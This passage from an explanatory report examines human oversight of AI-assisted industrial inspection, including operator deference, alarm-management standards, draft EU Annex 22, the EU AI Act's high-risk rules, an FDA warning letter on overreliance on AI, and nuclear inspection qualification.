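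Dividing the decision uses the knowledge of both groups. Quality staff set the escape limit, production chooses a threshold that meets it, and an outsider checks the results. If no threshold meets both the escape limit and the limit on false alerts, managers have to pay for more staff or a better model, or openly accept more escapes. A production manager who controlled the threshold alone could settle that conflict without telling anyone.

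When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing the AI, so each might leave problems to the other. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends that production, engineering, business and IT all contribute, but that one named person remain responsible. That person needs a deputy on every shift.

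The shift lead should be able to slow the line, hold parts or call in more staff, but not raise the threshold to clear a queue. Staff at Ringhals can't raise it, because the plant keeps using the frozen model that passed the qualification test. Suppliers need similar restrictions. Deloitte points out that a manufacturer remains accountable for its products when another company supplies the AI, and must keep control over updates. Otherwise, an overnight update could change the detection rate without anyone at the plant knowing.

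The power to stop the AI is separate from the power to stop the line. In the air traffic example, controllers can override a single output, while supervisors decide whether to switch the system on or off. Manufacturing Today proposes automatically reducing an AI's authority when data quality or production conditions change. A plant that lets the AI pass clear cases could, for instance, send every part to a person as soon as a lighting check fails. Since people inspect far more slowly than the AI, the plant must plan where to hold the parts or how far to slow the line.

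### When monitoring does harm

Managers who track agreement may be tempted to set a target for it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. It told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. The company called the algorithm only a guide, but employees who departed from it risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards.

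A target for how often inspectors agree with the AI can prevent them from correcting all of its errors. If the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, an inspector who corrects every error and changes nothing else agrees with it 95% of the time. To meet a 97% target, the inspector would have to leave at least 20 errors uncorrected.

A target for the response rate does less damage, but operators can meet it by opening and closing each alert. Speed targets have a similar effect, and Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A plant should track these rates without tying rewards to them, and set its targets for the share of planted defects found and the share of sound parts rejected. Operators can game even those targets if they can recognise the planted parts.

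Operators who know that managers can see every click may work to protect their individual scores, and small samples make those scores unfair. Suppose 12 equally good operators each find 80% of defects over the long run, and the plant gives each of them ten planted defects a quarter. In any quarter, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one operator will find five or fewer by luck alone.

Team-level figures avoid singling people out and become precise sooner, but they can hide an operator who needs help. Airports use individual scores to decide who needs more training, although Buser and colleagues found that a dependable score required more than 200 fictional threats. A factory could show individual results only to the operator and a trainer, and keep them out of decisions about pay and discipline. A California law signed in September 2026 prohibits employers from relying only on AI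 when disciplining or dismissing someone, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

Blame also discourages operators from overruling the AI. Operator A in the earlier example was wrong in 20 of 70 overrides but still improved on the AI's accuracy. If the plant had punished those 20 mistakes, the operator might also have stopped making the 50 correct overrides.

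The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the US Senate, would prohibit employers from punishing clinicians who overrule an AI in line with the bill's rules. It would also restrict the sharing of override data that identifies individuals and give non-managerial staff a place on a committee that oversees the AI, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*.

California's AB 2575 would have protected workers whether they followed the AI or overruled it, according to the California State Assembly. It would also have stopped a company from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overruled the AI. One critic told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield clinicians even when an override harmed a patient. A supporter replied that clinicians would still have to meet the normal standard of care. The governor vetoed two AI bills meant to protect health workers, as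 Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, and AB 2575 was apparently one of them.

A factory can adopt such protection without a law and meet the critic's objection by protecting only reasoned overrides. The operator picks a reason from a short list, as the X-ray readers did when they rejected an AI result, and adds a note or photograph if the case is unusual. A reviewer then asks whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator could see at the time, even if the part later proves defective. The reviewer should apply the same test to an operator who accepted a wrong output. Otherwise, overruling the AI could become the safer choice for the operator even when the AI is probably right.

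## What standards and laws require

Of the rules that apply most directly to AI-assisted inspection, some limit the number of alarms, some require tests of the model, and others require a trained person to review its output. None limits how far operators may defer to an AI. Several apply to only one industry, and two of the most relevant are not yet in force.

### Alarm rules from the control room

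Three documents describe how to manage excessive alarms in refineries, chemical plants and power stations, a problem that long predates AI. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. All three are voluntary, although safety regulators often treat them as good practice.

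Under ISA-18.2, an alarm alerts the operator to a problem that requires a timely response, so a signal that requires no action shouldn't be an alarm. A company first writes an alarm policy, which defines what counts as an alarm, who may change one and how well the system should perform. A team then records each alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take and the time available, and removes any alarm it can't justify. After that, the company tracks alarm rates, controls changes and audits the system.

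The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 gives these targets for each operator, based on at least 30 days of data:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average number of alarms per hour | About 6 is very likely acceptable; about 12 is the most an operator can manage |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Less than about 1% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent ones | At most 1% to 5% |
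| Alarms that switch on and off rapidly | None |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

EEMUA 191 similarly treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable.

Most inspection lines would fail to meet these targets. If the 10,000 parts in the earlier example go through the line in an eight-hour shift, the loose threshold produces about 68 alerts an hour and the strict one about 18. To get below 12 an hour, the plant would have to raise the threshold until the AI missed about 11 of the 50 defects.

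That would be a poor reason to raise it. The targets are for people who run a process and have to interrupt that work to diagnose each alarm, and 12 alarms an hour leaves them five minutes for each. An inspector at a manual station only examines alerts, and at eight seconds each, 68 alerts an hour take nine minutes. A plant should therefore calculate its own limit from the time a check takes and the inspector's other duties.

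The policy, the justification and the audit suit inspection better than the numbers do. A model produces one score instead of hundreds of separate alarms, but a team can still review the kinds of mark that trigger an alert and decide what the operator should do about each. If a harmless weld boundary never requires action, the plant should retrain the model to ignore it. The target for the ten most frequent alarms is useful for the same reason. On the Washington Metro, a few track circuits produced most of the alerts, so a weekly list of the most frequent sources would have shown engineers which circuits to investigate.

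The standards count alarms, and a count can't show whether operators judged them correctly. An operator who confirms every alert without looking and one who examines each carefully produce the same alarm rate. Defects that the AI misses don't appear in the count, so a plant could meet every target by letting more defects through.

### Draft Annex 22 on medicines

The European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines may soon include an annex on AI, which PIC/S published for consultation in July 2025. The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would apply to a model that accepts or rejects vials.

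The draft allows only static models in these uses, so a model can't keep learning from inspectors' verdicts while in use, the way the one at the CMS particle detector does. The draft also requires that the same input always give the same output. The frozen model at Ringhals would meet both conditions.

Several clauses concern the evidence that the model works:

| Clause | What the manufacturer should do | What it means for inspection |
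|---|---|---|
| 3.2 and 5.2 | Divide the test data into subgroups, such as types and severity of defect, with enough data in each | Finding all of 59 defects supports a 95% detection rate for one type only, so ten types would need 590 |
| 4.1 | Choose suitable measures, such as sensitivity, specificity or precision | The measures include the AI's detection rate and alert validity |
| 4.3 | Set the pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces | The manufacturer has to know how many defects its human inspectors found |
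| 5.3 | Verify the labels in the test data, for example with several independent experts or laboratory tests | One operator's routine verdict is not enough |
| 5.6 | Fully justify any generated test data | Virtual defects would need a justification |

Two of these measures can make an inspection system look better than it is. At the loose threshold, the AI's precision is 77% in a test where 15% of items are defective, but only 9% on the line, where defects are rarer. Clause 4.3 also sets the pass mark for the model alone. Suppose human inspectors used to find 80% of defects, the new model flags 90%, and operators confirm 85% of those. The model passes, but the inspection as a whole now finds 76.5% of defects, fewer than before.

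Clause 3.3 requires monitoring the operator "like any other manual process" if the manufacturer has tested the model less because a person makes the decision. The manufacturer should also describe the operator's responsibility. Clause 10.5 applies the same condition to record-keeping. Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how thoroughly the manufacturer has tested the model.

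ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a summary for the medicines industry, lists both duties but omits the condition. The condition matters because a manufacturer that has fully tested its model has no duty under these two clauses to monitor the operator, yet operators may stop checking a model that is reliable. The draft is strictest about operators who use a less tested model, though they may have more reason to stay alert.

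Monitoring an operator "like any other manual process" may also miss deference. An inspector who finds 95% of the defects in a qualification kit when working alone may find fewer when an AI has already passed the container. To detect this drop, the manufacturer would have to run the test with the AI on and include containers that the AI classifies incorrectly.

Under clause 9.2, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of accepting or rejecting an item when its confidence is very low. This resembles the grey channel that some manufacturers already use, but it doesn't help when the model is wrong but has high confidence. The clause also doesn't specify what should happen to undecided items, so a manufacturer could send its inspectors more of them than they can examine properly.

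Under clause 10.1, the manufacturer must document any change to the model, the system or the process around it, and decide whether to retest the model. It must fully justify a decision not to retest. A new threshold clearly counts as a change. On a natural reading, a new screen layout or a shorter time per item also counts, since both are part of the process that the model assists. But the clause requires a decision only about retesting the model, and a shorter time per item may make operators defer more without changing the model's results.

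Clauses 10.2 to 10.4 require the manufacturer to detect unauthorised changes, track the model's performance and check whether the incoming data still resemble the data the model was tested for. The draft gives a change in lighting as an example of what this monitoring should catch. It has no similar clause on monitoring for changes in how often operators accept the model's errors.

Manufacturers can use the draft of Annex 22 to prepare, but its wording may still change. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22: EMA Workshop on AI in GMP* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, to gather expert advice on the annex. The agency was reconsidering the draft's exclusion of generative AI from critical uses, after companies argued in the consultation for allowing it. It expected to report on the workshop but announced no date for the final annex.

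### Which inspection systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and many inspection systems are not high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. It can also qualify if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

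*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first route in July 2026. An AI system used solely for aspects of quality control that don't affect safety is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if its maker intended it for something else.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment, list false negatives, false positives and drift as possible failures. They also give an example close to inspection, an AI system that detects whether safety-related parts are worn and need replacing. Such a system has a safety function because missing a worn part could lead to someone being injured.

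The table applies these rules to some typical systems. The classifications are interpretations, since neither document deals with these exact cases.

| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A camera that looks for scratches on cooker hoods | Not high-risk | A missed scratch endangers nobody |
| A model that inspects vials of medicine | Not high-risk by the product route | The Act's list of product laws covers medical devices but not medicines |
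| A system built into a lift that detects worn parts | High-risk | It has a safety function, and lifts need an outside assessment |
| A factory camera that inspects brake parts | Unclear | A miss could be dangerous, but the camera is not part of the brake |
| A model that reads ultrasonic data at a power station | Unclear | Annex III covers safety components used in supplying electricity |
| An AI that rates inspectors' performance | High-risk | Annex III covers AI that evaluates workers |

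The brake camera is the hardest to classify. The draft guidelines describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. By that description, a camera at the end of a production line is not a safety component, even if the defects it misses are dangerous. But the guidelines also say a system can be high-risk when its supplier sells it separately or provides it as a remote service. The consultation closed on July 23, 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) expected a final version by the end of the year.

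For the uses in Annex III, the classification can depend on how the AI and the operator share the work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only improves the result of work that a person has already completed. An AI that provides a second check after a full human inspection might qualify. The case would be much weaker for an AI that decides which data the analyst sees, because it strongly influences the outcome. A supplier that claims the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system.

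### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops or sells it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. The article's term for this is automation bias.

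Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The general warning that Bertović gave some of her trainees had no measurable effect on how they rated the aid. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the risk itself. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people use AI. A standard could, for example, require a provider to report how many wrong outputs trained users accepted in a test.

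For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act usually requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for industrial inspection, even where a missed crack could kill someone.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the plant that uses the system. As the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out, the plant must:

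- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- stop using the system and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
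- tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system

Some of these duties would help a plant manage deference. Six months of logs are enough for the quarterly reviews described in the previous section if the logs include the operator's decision as well as the AI's output. Inspectors arguably lack the authority that Article 26 requires if they risk punishment for overruling the AI, and the support it requires if they have only two seconds per image. But a plant could comply on paper with training certificates and a job description, and Article 26 doesn't require it to measure how often its inspectors catch the AI's errors.

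The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. The list of provisions these requirements must reflect, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of an inspection machine with a high-risk safety component would therefore have to design it for human oversight, but the factory using it might have no matching duty under these rules to assign trained people to oversee it.

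The Act's duty on AI literacy also covers systems that are not high-risk. Since the amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the cooker-hood factory, this may be the only duty in the Act that affects how operators use the camera's alerts.

### When the high-risk rules apply

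The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. The general date had been August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

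The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could still define how providers should test human oversight, which the articles do not specify.

### A warning letter about overreliance

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised a small Michigan drug company that made homeopathic products for "overreliance on artificial intelligence" in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The letter also describes insects and filth in the building, and products released without tests for microbes. The case did not involve AI inspection.

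The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, and had not checked that they met the rules. It had also sold products without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed out the missing validation, the company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because the requirement had never appeared in the AI's output.

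The FDA treated the failure to review the documents as violating an existing rule on quality control. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear every output. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the earlier letters concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, so this one extends the agency's scrutiny to how manufacturers use AI.

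The company had made an error of omission, in the sense used earlier for defects, by assuming that a legal duty didn't exist because the AI hadn't mentioned it. The FDA didn't accept that excuse, and a manufacturer should not expect a similar one to work when its inspection model fails to flag a contaminated vial. The letter requires a person to clear each output but gives no test of whether that person would notice a mistake.

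### Nuclear inspection in the United States

Federal regulations require US nuclear plants to follow the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Under the code, analysts must pass a blind test before they analyse ultrasonic data from important welds. Candidates use a specified procedure and equipment to search specimens for flaws whose positions are kept secret.

The industry is now working out how to fit AI into this system. The agenda for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) annual meeting with the industry on inspection methods, held in January 2026, lists industry talks on a protocol for qualifying AI, human factors, AI-assisted inspections of the tubes in reactor lids, and AI for hand-held ultrasonic scans (NRC, 2026). NRC staff also gave their perspective on AI, and another talk covered commercial tools that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is evaluating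 for the NRC.

EPRI's proposed exam would test the model first and then the analyst who reviews what it flagged. The Swedish qualification for Ringhals followed the same order. Both test whether the AI and the analyst together find the flaws, so they suit the problem better than any of the rules above.

Passing an exam can't show how carefully analysts will check the AI's work after months in which it has made no visible mistake. Exam candidates know that they are being tested and that the specimens contain flaws, so they have every reason to check. US regulations already require analysts to practise each year on material with cracks, and a utility could use part of that time to have them work with an AI whose output includes deliberately added errors.

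Using the AI only as a backup avoids the new exam, but the analyst's existing qualification shows how well they search when nobody will check after them. If they search less carefully because they know the AI will follow, the qualification overstates their performance, and nothing in the arrangement would reveal this.

### The AI, the operator or both

The regimes differ most in whose performance they require a company to measure.

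| Regime | The AI | The operator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-management standards | Number and pattern of alarms | Workload, but not correct judgement | Nothing |
| Draft Annex 22 | Detection, false alerts and drift | Consistent performance, if the model had less testing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Accuracy, and operation in use | Competence, training and authority, but no error rate | "Effective" oversight, with no set measure |
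| FDA warning letter | Nothing | Whether an authorised person cleared the output | Nothing |
| EPRI's proposed exam | Every flawed region flagged | Ability to judge the flagged data | Result of the blind test |

The nuclear industry can test an inspector and an AI together because it already had specimens with known flaws and a tradition of blind exams. Medicine manufacturers have kits of defective containers, so they could do the same with little extra equipment. The AI Act covers products as different as lifts and recruitment software, so a single test would not suit them all. Its technical standards could still require each provider to choose a measure of how well the person and the AI perform together, and to publish the result.

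### Does a required reviewer give false security?

Critics of these rules argue that a human reviewer can make an unsafe system look safe. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Walter warns that people stop worrying about an AI once they know someone is overseeing it, even though reviewers don't always judge its decisions well.

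There is good evidence of operator deference in inspection. In Bertović's study, trainees accepted more than half of the errors planted in their aid's reports. The problem is worse when reviewers see only the parts the AI flags, because they can save sound parts from scrap but can't catch defects the AI missed.

Under draft Annex 22, a manufacturer might test its model less because a person reviews every rejected vial. But nobody reviews the accepted vials, so the model alone decides those. The draft would be safer if it stated that human review of only the rejected vials does not justify reduced testing.

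*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, collects arguments for human oversight: people can correct some of an AI's errors, consider circumstances the system doesn't account for, and, unlike software, be held responsible. But it also finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

The first argument holds in some inspections. The airport screeners caught many of the bombs their system missed, and the Siemens workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. In both cases, people could see the whole image and had time to search it. The argument from responsibility is weaker, because making someone responsible doesn't make them more likely to see a defect. It can also be unfair to hold them responsible if the plant sets a pace too fast for a proper check.

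A plant can find out whether operator review catches defects the AI misses by running parts with known defects through its own line. If the AI and operator together find no more of these defects than the AI does alone, the plant can't count the review as protection against missed defects, though the review may still save good parts from being rejected or satisfy a legal duty.
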